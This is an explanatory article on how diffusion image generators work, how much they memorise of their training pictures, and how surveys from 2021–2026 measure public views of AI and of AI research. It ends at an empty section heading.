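# Public views of AI research as beneficial, and the disputed value of AI image generators

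## What AI research and image generators are

Artificial intelligence (AI) research develops new methods or knowledge about AI, or uses AI to produce knowledge in another science. An image generator is a system, trained on very many captioned pictures, that makes or edits a picture from a written request. The public, meaning adults who do not research or build AI for a living, mostly hears both called "AI", and its opinion of AI is hard to interpret. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of US adults from February 2026, in which 49% used chatbots such as ChatGPT but only 16% expected AI to affect society positively over the next 20 years.

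Some of that gap may come from the word "AI" itself. Someone asked about "AI" could be thinking of a homework helper, a new drug or a fake photograph of a politician, and there is no reason one opinion should apply to all of them.

### Research and product

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) is research on AI itself. The researchers trained pairs of image-making networks on separate sets of pictures to find out what such networks learn, and published their findings and code. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, applies AI to another science. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and biologists use the predictions to guide or replace slow laboratory measurements. Images 2.6 is a product that OpenAI released on 4 November 2026 in ChatGPT and for outside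 developers. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's image tools produce 4 billion pictures a week.

Anyone can use a published finding, even for purposes its authors never considered, whereas a product has an owner who sets the price, decides which requests to refuse and can withdraw it. So a person can, without contradiction, think well of research into how networks process images and badly of a particular image generator, or find the generator useful and the research a waste of public money.

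AI research and image generators are closely linked in practice. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway published latent diffusion, the method behind the generator Stable Diffusion, in December 2021. The start-up Stability AI released the generator to the public eight months later. Many practitioners (people who research or build AI, in a university or a company) do both for the same employer.

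### How a diffusion image generator works

The image generators that became famous in 2022 are diffusion models. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) calls them "nothing more than image denoisers". That description is fair, but it doesn't explain how removing noise can produce a picture of anything.

The developers begin by collecting pictures and captions. Those for Stable Diffusion came from LAION, a public index of pictures on the web and the text that accompanies each one. Training then runs through a very large number of rounds. In each round the program takes a clean picture $x$, picks a random step $t$ between 0 and a last step $T$, and mixes the picture with random noise $\varepsilon$, which looks like the static on an old television:

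$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as $t$ grows, so the early steps leave the picture nearly clean and the last ones leave almost nothing but static. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs an estimate of the noise, $f_\theta(x_t,t)$, where $\theta$ are its parameters, or adjustable numbers. The error is the squared difference $\|\varepsilon - f_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it.

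Many different clean pictures could lie under the same static, so no network can recover the original for certain. The estimate with the smallest expected error is an average over all the pictures that could be there, each weighted by its probability. Kadkhodaie and colleagues rely on an equation about that average which goes back to Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961. Let $y$ be a clean picture plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $p_\sigma(y)$ be the probability density of such noisy pictures. Then

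$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]-y}{\sigma^2}$$

The left side of the equation is the direction in which probability rises fastest. The right side is the step from the noisy picture to the best estimate of the clean one, divided by the variance of the noise. A network that removes noise well can therefore also be used to work out how to change a jumble of pixels so that it looks more like a picture from the collection.

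To generate a picture, the program starts from pure random noise. The network estimates the noise, and the program removes part of it, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so the same request seldom gives the same result twice.

The network learns from captions how words relate to pictures. During training, it receives each noisy picture with its caption, which a separate language encoder has turned into a list of numbers. If the caption mentions a horse on the moon, some of the pictures that might lie under the noise become much more likely than others, and training adjusts the network's estimates to reflect this. When a user later types a request, it takes the caption's place and steers every round of noise removal toward pictures that match it.

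Diffusion is no longer the only method in wide use. The generator that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in March 2025 is autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before, much as a chatbot produces text. It also depends on training pictures, which raises the same question of what it retains from them, but the measurements below come from diffusion models.

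### What a model keeps of its training pictures

A trained model stores general patterns, the looks associated with particular names and styles, and near-copies of a small number of pictures, most of which appeared many times in the training data. It does not store its training pictures as files that it looks up or pastes together.

Stable Diffusion is too small to hold a full archive of its training pictures. Nasr and colleagues report that it had 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million pictures, or between five and six parameters per picture. One picture at the model's working size of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values.

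The experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues best shows the general patterns that image generators learn. They trained two networks on separate sets of face photographs, with no pictures in common, and varied the size of the sets from 1 picture to 100,000. They then started both networks from the same static. With 100 pictures or fewer, each network reproduced faces from its own training set. With 1,000, the output still resembled a particular training picture, with some distortions. With 100,000, the two networks made nearly the same face, and it resembled nothing in either set. Because the networks shared no training pictures, this similarity can only have come from what faces have in common and from the networks' own design.

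Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small diffusion models on thumbnail pictures, drew 500 samples from each model, and counted how many were copies of training pictures. With 100 training pictures, 483 of the 500 samples were copies, and together they reproduced 96 of the 100 pictures. The count fell to 103 with 500 training pictures, to 2 with 1,000 (6 in a second run), and to none with 50,000. Three times as much training on 1,000 pictures raised the count to 24, so copying depends on the amount of training as well as the number of pictures.

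Commercial generators train on far larger collections, but some still copy training pictures because many pictures appear on the web repeatedly. If a picture occurs hundreds of times, the network has hundreds of chances to fit it. Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption. They then looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 were almost identical, which different starting static should prevent. From 175 million generated pictures, they recovered near-copies of 109 training pictures. That is about 3 in 10,000 of the pictures most exposed to copying, and ordinary requests should produce near-copies far less often.

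Google's Imagen, a larger model with 2 billion parameters, copied training pictures at a higher rate in the same study. It reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures and 3 of 500 unusual pictures that occurred only once, so removing duplicates would not have prevented every copy.

Removing duplicate pictures from the training data does help reduce copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes exact copying as much rarer in newer models whose developers had done this. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produces mainly "template" copies, which repeat the layout of a training picture with some details changed. The exact extent of copying is uncertain even for the older version 1.4. Majhi and Bagchi re-tested 61 pictures from a benchmark of known copies and confirmed 36, using a statistical procedure that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. A variant more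 sensitive to occasional copying confirmed 46.

When Nasr and colleagues requested a photograph of Barack Obama from Stable Diffusion, the model produced a recognisable picture of him that did not closely match any training picture. Under their definition the model had memorised nothing, although it had plainly learned what Obama looks like. A model can learn to imitate a named artist or style in the same way if enough captions contain the name. Engineers and lawyers still disagree on whether a model that can output near-copies "contains" its training pictures.

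### From 2022 to the end of 2026

Researchers proposed diffusion models in 2015, but other methods made better pictures until about 2021. In 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 to the public, and Midjourney released its image generator of the same name. Stable Diffusion came out that August, and anyone could download its parameters and run it at home.

On 29 August 2022, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a picture Jason M. Allen made with Midjourney, won the non-professional category for digital art and digitally manipulated photography in the Colorado State Fair's art competition. The category had 18 pictures by 11 people, and the first prize was $300. Allen said he went through at least 624 prompts and revisions, then edited the result in Photoshop and enlarged it with another AI program. He had disclosed Midjourney on his entry. The two judges later said they hadn't known Midjourney used AI, but would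 have given him the prize anyway. The win caused little fuss at the fair but angered artists on social media. From 2023 the fair required entrants to say whether they had used AI. In September 2023 the US Copyright Office issued its final refusal to register the picture.

In March 2025, OpenAI built its new image generator into ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting family snapshots and famous photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, and the trend spread across social media to people with no interest in art competitions. To make one of these images, they only had to upload a photograph and type one sentence.

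Google released its own popular generator, Nano Banana, that August, and *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* credits it with bringing over 10 million new users to the company's Gemini app within weeks. Google released a stronger version in November. OpenAI rushed out a response in December that included a separate area for images in ChatGPT. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) likens this area to a "creative studio", using OpenAI's phrase.

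Users were making more than 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The figure of 4 billion for Images 2.6 came two months later. Google began moving its Pics editor to Nano Banana 2.1 on 16 November. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google promises more legible text and fewer changes to parts of a picture that the user wanted left alone.

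Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks generators by blind votes between pairs of pictures, with a score like the Elo rating in chess. These are the best-placed models of the top five companies, from a ranking that predates Images 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1, with two models from 2022 for comparison:

| Generator | Company | Released | Score | Price per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
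| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | September 2026 | 1195 | $210.70 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | August 2026 | 1153 | $60.00 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | August 2026 | 1148 | $38.90 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | February 2026 | 1124 | $67.00 |
| Muse Image | Meta | July 2026 | 1112 | $10.00 |
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | September 2022 | 542 | $20.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stability AI | October 2022 | 455 | $44.00 |

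On the usual Elo formula, the rating gap between OpenAI's 2022 and 2026 models means that voters would prefer the newer model's picture about 98 times in 100. People who formed an opinion of generated pictures in 2022 were judging much cruder ones.

### The people involved

Users type the requests. Gottfried and colleagues found that 24% of US adults say they use chatbots to make or edit images or videos. Viewers come across the results in a feed, an advertisement or a news story, often with no way to tell how they were made.

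Artists, here including illustrators, photographers and designers, can be involved in several ways at once. Their work may be among the training pictures, their customers may turn to generators, and some of them, like Allen, use generators themselves. The companies build the generators, choose the training pictures and set the rules of use. Researchers develop the methods and also look for faults in them. Several of those who extracted copies of training pictures from Google's Imagen worked at Google.

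The people shown in the pictures may have had no dealings with the other people involved. Some appear in the training collections. Nasr and colleagues extracted near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, and 58% of these were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. LAION, one of the training collections, included medical images of patients that nobody had meant to release. Other people become involved later, when a user types their name or uploads their photograph.

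## What people mean when they say AI does good or harm

Perceived benefit is the good a person believes AI does or will do, which may differ from the good it actually does. Surveys measure only the belief. A person who says "AI does good" may mean good for herself or for society, now or in twenty years, before or after subtracting the harm. She may be reporting her own experience or making a forecast. Pollsters choose among these meanings when they write their questions, and some of the apparent disagreement between their results comes from those choices.

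### Good for whom, when, and after subtracting what

Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 how AI would affect society and their own lives over the next 20 years. For society, 16% expected a positive impact, 40% a negative one, and 31% both equally, while 13% weren't sure. For their own lives, 23% expected a positive impact, 31% a negative one, and 27% both equally, while 19% weren't sure. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 24 percentage points for society, but by only 8 for respondents' own lives.

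The gap appears in other polls too. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll by the research firm Ipsos, in which 42% called AI good for society and 57% called it bad, while 50% called it good for them personally and 49% called it bad. Balara's *How do voters feel about AI?* (2025) reports a Fox News survey in which half of voters thought AI was a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% thought it was good for society in general.

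It may look as if someone must be wrong here, since society consists of people like those giving the answers. But suppose AI brings person $i$ a benefit $b_i$ and a harm $h_i$. The net benefit to society is the sum over everyone affected:

$$N=\sum_i (b_i-h_i)$$

Judging AI's effect on society means estimating the sum of its effects on everyone, and the effect on one's own life is only one part of that sum. The sum can be negative even if half of people benefit, if the losers lose more than the winners gain. It also includes effects on children, whom these polls did not interview.

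When people judge the risk to society, they also seem to count harms that the typical person doesn't feel. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 40.3% of Americans saw generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT and Midjourney that produce text or pictures) as very or extremely risky for society. Only 32% saw it as that risky for the average American. Either severe harm to a minority or damage to things people share, such as trustworthy news, would explain the difference.

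Some respondents are probably also too hopeful about their own prospects. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll from March, found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Both groups could be right if employers mostly stop hiring and keep their current staff, but that probably wouldn't protect everyone who feels safe.

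Answers about "my life" also vary with household income. In households with incomes above $200,000, 52% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, and 41% expected more harm. In households with incomes below $50,000, 26% expected more good and 60% more harm. Workers in the richer households were also more likely to use AI in their jobs (62% against 11%).

Answers can depend on the period people have in mind, because a person can find AI harmless today and still expect it to do great damage by 2046. Pew's February question asked people to look 20 years ahead. Quinnipiac asked what AI "will do" without giving a date, and 55% of all adults expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. But 47% thought AI currently affected their daily lives only a little or not at all, so many of the 55% were probably predicting future harm.

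A gross benefit is the good alone, and a net benefit is the good minus the harm. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, measured both in a survey of 2,002 UK adults about AI chatbots. Of these, 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% felt worried about the potential risks. The two figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have felt both. Respondents then gave a single verdict on a slider from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), and the average was 56.7. A headline could accurately report any one of these three results, but each would give readers a different impression of the same people.

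Finally, a person may have experienced a benefit in her own use of AI, or may only expect one, because she predicts it or has heard about it from others. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since only 49% used chatbots at all, about six in ten users reported experiencing a gain, although people can misjudge their own productivity. People can only have expectations about AI's effect on society over 20 years. A benefit that already exists also counts as expected if the person has only heard about it, as when someone who has never had a scan believes that AI helps doctors read scans.

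When Gottfried and colleagues asked which technology "AI" first brought to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots. About one in ten named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*, and roughly as many named images and videos. Opinions also vary by field. Quinnipiac's respondents were far more negative about AI in education (27% said more good than harm, 64% more harm than good) than in health care (43% and 45%).

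### Probability and opt-in samples

In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random, so the results can apply to the whole population. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers. Pew and Gallup repeatedly survey panels of people whom they first invited at random, mostly by mail.

Random selection makes it possible to calculate how far chance is likely to move a result. For a share $p$ among $n$ respondents, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

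$$1.96\sqrt{d\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the design effect, which allows for the extra uncertainty from weighting. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population in age, sex, education and so on. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a sample of 1,320 and a design effect of 1.67. With $p = 0.5$, the formula gives a margin of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. This margin covers only chance, not the additional error that arises if people who dislike AI are more willing to take part or if the question is slanted.

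An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, often people who have joined a website that pays them to answer surveys. Weighting can give such a sample the right number of pensioners or Scots, but it can't correct for a trait nobody measured, such as being unusually comfortable with computers. Some volunteers also click through the questions carelessly. For example, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports that 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

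### Five American surveys

Max Roser, writing for the statistics website Our World in Data, left out opt-in polls and compared five surveys with probability samples, all from 2026. Their questions differ a good deal:

- Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.
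- In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), people chose between more harm than good, more good than harm, and equal amounts of each.
- Annenberg asked about "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S." over the next 10 years. There were five answers, from very positive to very negative, with "equal" in the middle.
- Quinnipiac asked "do you think AI will do more good than harm" or the reverse, with regard to the respondent's day-to-day life. It offered no middle answer.
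- The Ipsos poll, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), asked whether AI is good or bad for society, with degrees up to "extremely". The good and bad answers add up to 99%, which leaves no room for a middle answer.

The last column of the table shows the share of positive answers after excluding everyone who gave a middle answer or no opinion.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative | Middle | Positive | Positive, of those taking a side |
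|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 15% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% | 19% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 39% | 35% | 18% | 32% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% | not offered | 34% | 38% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 57% | not offered | 42% | 42% |

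Negative answers lead in all five surveys, by far more than chance could explain. This result holds across different pollsters, methods and wordings, and there is little reason to doubt it. But the size of the lead varies from about four to three in the Ipsos poll to nearly six to one in Pew's survey, so quoting a single survey can make Americans look either fairly evenly divided or overwhelmingly hostile to AI.

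### What the middle answer does

Pew's 37% in the middle could account for much of the difference. Suppose Pew had not offered "equally", and a fraction $q$ of those people had chosen the positive answer instead. The positive share would then be

$$9 + 37q$$

The simplest guess is that they would have split as everyone else did, 52 to 9. Then $q$ is about 0.15, and the result is roughly 85 to 15 against AI, which is still far from the Ipsos result. To reach 42% positive, $q$ would have to be about 0.89, meaning that 33 of the 37 points would have to go to the positive side. The remaining 4 would bring the negative side to 56%, one point below the 57% that Ipsos found.

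So one population could have produced both results, but only if nearly everyone in the middle leaned positive. The Ipsos figures make that unlikely. Apart from the 2% who called AI extremely good for society and the 17% who called it extremely bad, opinion was evenly split, 40% to 40%. If the people who choose a middle answer mostly have mild opinions like these, about half of Pew's middle group leaned positive. With $q = 0.5$, the positive share would be about 28%, three times what Pew found but well short of 42%. A middle answer would still draw a larger fraction of the favourable side than of the unfavourable side, because nearly all the favourable opinions were mild (40 of the 42 points, against 40 of the 57). The last column of the table fits this explanation. If a middle answer drew the same fraction from each side, that column would not change, but the positive share is lower in all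 three surveys that offered a middle answer. It is lowest in Pew's and Gallup's, which had no "somewhat positive" answer for mild supporters.

Strictly, though, the two questions are not comparable, because Pew asked how people felt about AI and Ipsos asked them to judge it. A patient may be more concerned than excited about an operation and still be sure that it will do her good. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, whereas Ipsos, four months later, asked different people about AI and society. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of the same sample the same question and offer the middle answer to only one half.

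Some people who answer "equally" do have mixed feelings, rather than a leaning they keep to themselves. Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately, and 35% were at least somewhat excited while 80% were at least somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. Making these people choose a side gives a clearer result but may describe them less accurately.

### The trend since 2021

Pew has asked its question six times since November 2021. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results for all adults and by age:

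| Year | More concerned | Equally | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all the overall rise came between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks before the first of those two surveys. The timing suggests that ChatGPT, and the publicity and warnings that followed, made people more concerned, although a poll can't separate those causes. A change of wording doesn't explain the jump, because the wording changed before it. In 2021 Pew used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, but it had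 dropped both by December 2022, when concern was only a point higher than in 2021.

The overall figure has hardly changed since 2023, but only because age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults, once the least worried group, are now more worried than people their parents' age. Expected job losses may be part of the reason. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the US over 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

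In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The share choosing "equal amounts" fell from 57% in 2025 (Gallup, 2025) to 52% in 2026. Pew found Americans about as concerned in 2025 as in 2023, even though fewer of them told Gallup that AI was harmful on balance. The two results are compatible, because people can get used to a technology, decide that it does some good, and still worry about it. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who saw more harm than good also rose, from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026.

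Quinnipiac recorded the fastest change. From April 2025 to March 2026, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, which accounts for most of the net change. But opinion can also hold steady over a few months. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July, and found no significant change in the share expecting AI to harm the country.

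### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries Pew surveyed. In the first half of 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. The median shares were 34% more concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited. The United States and Italy had the largest shares of people who were more concerned, at 50% each, and South Korea had the smallest, at 16%.

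Much of the world appears enthusiastic about AI when the question is worded differently. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 reports a 2024 survey in which Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, as did 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Some of the gap must be real because it is so large. But Ipsos ran the survey online, and in countries where many people lack good internet access, its respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than the population, and such people often have the most to gain from AI products.

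The UK survey by Enock and Margetts shows how much the sample can matter. They recruited 2,002 respondents in December 2025 through Prolific, a website where people volunteer for studies. The sample matched the UK population in age, gender and region, and the researchers call it nationally representative, but they say it isn't a probability sample. In their survey, 92.7% of respondents had used an AI chatbot, compared with 40% in 2025 and 58% in 2026 in other UK surveys they cite.

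Other things being equal, people who used chatbots at least weekly scored 18.9 points higher on the slider from harm to benefit than people who used them less often. About 68% of the sample were weekly users, compared with 35% in the 2026 survey that Ipsos conducted for the BBC. Multiplying that difference of 33 percentage points by 18.9 gives a rough correction of about 6 points, which lowers the average from 56.7 to 50.5, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. The correction assumes that Prolific's volunteers differ from other people only in how often they use chatbots, which is unlikely to be quite true. Still, the mildly favourable average could easily come from the choice of sample.

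Enock and Margetts asked Britons only about chatbots, while the American surveys asked about AI in general, so the results don't show that Britons like AI better than Americans do.

### A daily user who thinks AI is bad for society

An office worker who uses a chatbot every day to draft letters and finds it helpful can, without contradicting herself, tell a pollster that AI is bad for society. Help with the letters is an experienced benefit to her, now, while her verdict on society is a judgement of net benefit to everyone. In a similar result, 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, saw a "striking" contradiction in this, but people can consistently use a source they don't trust if they check it.

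An invented example makes this exact. In a town of 100 people, each person who uses AI gains 10 units of well-being a year. Each user also costs every other resident 0.2 units, through fake pictures, junk messages and lost work. Economists call this an external cost, a harm that falls on people who neither made nor chose the thing that caused it. If all 100 use AI, each resident's yearly balance is

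$$10 - 99\times 0.2 = -9.8$$

The whole town loses 980 units. But if the office worker alone gives up AI, she loses her 10 units and still suffers the harm from her neighbours' use, which leaves her at −19.8. She can therefore truthfully say that using AI benefits her, that AI makes her own life worse on balance, and that AI is bad for society. "Good for me" can refer to the value of using AI in a world that has it or the value of living in such a world. A pollster who asks people whether AI is good for them personally could get an answer in either sense.

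The example shows only that the beliefs are consistent. With different numbers, AI would benefit the town overall. Consistency also doesn't settle whether she should keep using it. In this town, her use gives her 10 units and takes 19.8 from her neighbours, so a utilitarian, who counts everyone's well-being equally, would tell her to stop.

Annenberg classed adults as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and about 34% had. In June and July 2026, 29% of these heavy users expected AI's impact on the United States to be positive, 29% expected it to be negative, and 37% expected it to be equal parts positive and negative. So roughly one American adult in ten uses AI often and expects it to harm the country.

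Heavy users are still much more favourable than people who had not used AI in the past month, of whom 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already like it may use it more. Age complicates both explanations. Annenberg found that adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to be heavy users (37% against 21%), but also more likely to expect AI to harm the country (47% against 30%).

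## How people judge AI research apart from AI products

Americans think far better of AI in medical research than of AI in general, and most support research that involves AI, though fewer want the government to fund it. There is little other evidence, because pollsters usually ask about AI as a whole or about fields such as education and health care. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which 99 dealt with AI in general. The other topics it listed included security (29 studies), health care (26) and art and design (8), but not AI research.

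### Support for research, and for paying for it

The most direct questions about research come from a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.2% at least somewhat agreed that they supported "research that involves artificial intelligence", while 19.5% disagreed. Support was lower for federal funding of such research (46.5% agreed and 32.2% disagreed) and for industry funding (52.1% agreed and 24.2% disagreed).

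The same American respondents were less positive about AI itself. Only 25.5% expected it to be mostly or very beneficial for society, and 48.6% expected it to be mostly or very risky. The 25.5% can't be compared directly with the 61.2% who supported AI research, because the 61.2% includes people who only "somewhat" agreed, while the 25.5% leaves out the 49.5% who called AI "somewhat beneficial". If the "somewhat" answers are counted for both, 61.2% supported the research and 75% saw some benefit in AI. Without them, the figures are 33% and 25.5%. Someone may also support AI research because she thinks AI is dangerous and wants people to work on making it safer.

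The wording may have raised support too. Eom and colleagues first showed respondents a description of AI that included medical research, along with self-driving cars, military programs and law enforcement. People also tend to agree with statements in polls. But neither problem explains why support fell by about 15 percentage points when the statement included federal money, because the description and format stayed the same. At least one respondent in seven supported the research but not federal funding for it. Politics is probably part of the reason. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans (48.7% and 47.0%) called the risk to society high, yet 54.3% of Democrats supported federal funding, against 44.6% of Republicans.

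"Research that involves artificial intelligence" could mean a biologist using AlphaFold or an engineer building a larger chatbot. Other questions in the survey come closer to separating the two. When asked about using AI in science and technology, 45.4% of respondents thought it would make life better for the average person and 34.9% thought it would make life worse. Most expected unintended harm (69.5%), and about half expected unintended benefits (51.7%). Respondents were split on whether it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits, with 35.6% agreeing and 33.8% disagreeing. About a quarter (26.5%) thought that creating AI was wrong whatever the benefits. Opinion therefore seems a little more favorable toward using AI in science than toward building it, though the questions differ too much to be sure.

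### Medical research and other fields

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its randomly recruited panel about AI's likely impact on 13 areas over the next 10 years. Medical research and discoveries was the only area where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one. The table compares expectations for this area with those for the United States as a whole, using answers from February and March 2026.

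| Group | Medical research: positive | Medical research: negative | US as a whole: positive | US as a whole: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57% | 16% | 17% | 42% |
| Had not used AI in the past month | 31% | 27% | 11% | 46% |
| Light users | 52% | 17% | 15% | 47% |
| Heavy users | 72% | 10% | 23% | 34% |
| Ages 18–29 | 43% | 25% | 9% | 53% |
| Ages 65 and over | 63% | 9% | 21% | 32% |

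The difference appears in every group, including young adults, who are the most pessimistic about AI overall. On medical research, 57% of both Democrats and Republicans gave positive answers. In the same survey, 22% of respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on the creative arts and 43% expected a negative one.

People's views of AI in medical research are a poor guide to their views of AI research in general, because nearly everyone wants better medicine. Someone could welcome an AI-designed cancer drug but see no point in a new way of training image generators. Annenberg didn't ask about AI in physics or mathematics, or about research into AI itself.

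Public approval of medical AI also seems to depend on whether the question is about advances or care. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that 59% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm for "medical advances". When it asked about "health care" in March 2026, the figure was 43%. The share expecting more good than harm in daily life fell by only 4 points over the same period, so the change of wording probably accounts for much of the 16-point difference. An "advance" is good by definition, while "health care" also includes uses such as chatbots answering patients who wanted a doctor.

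Two polls from September 2026 found similarly mixed feelings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and the public as a whole wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. The answer about development is one of the few recent ones that concern work on AI itself, although "development" covers products as well as research. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for *The Economist* in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The parties can therefore disagree sharply about AI's dangers while holding the same hopes for medical research.

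People also recognise research as one of the industry's aims without trusting the industry much. In May, CBS News (2026) asked which uses of AI the companies and developers behind it were trying to encourage. Of those asked, 71% said yes to scientific and medical advances, 78% to replacing human workers, and 78% to gaining more power for the companies and developers themselves. At least 49% must therefore have believed that the industry wanted both to advance science and medicine and to replace human workers.

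Biały and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. In the studies they reviewed, people tended to support AI where it added to what humans could do, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust it where it replaced human judgement or threatened civil liberties. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* similarly describes Americans as open to AI in weather forecasting, medicine and other data-heavy tasks. People can picture an illustrator losing a job to AI much more easily than they can picture someone losing one to a program that searches for new drugs.

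### Pew's comparison of the public and experts

People who work on AI are much less gloomy about it than the public. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, all surveyed between August and October 2024. They found the experts by inviting authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. The adults were a probability sample, but the expert results represent only the experts who replied, because there is no census of AI experts to weight them against.

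| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| Positive impact on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| Positive impact on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| Positive impact on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
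| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

Pew Research Center found the widest gaps between AI experts and the public on work and the economy. The public was most positive about medical care, and more than twice as many people expected AI to do good there as in the economy, but that category covers hospitals and doctors as well as research. Only small minorities of either group expected AI to do good in elections or news. More than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

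These answers are two years old. By June 2026, the share of the public expecting fewer jobs had risen to 71%, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The experts may have changed their minds as well, but the expert survey has not been repeated.

### Loakman and Lin's survey

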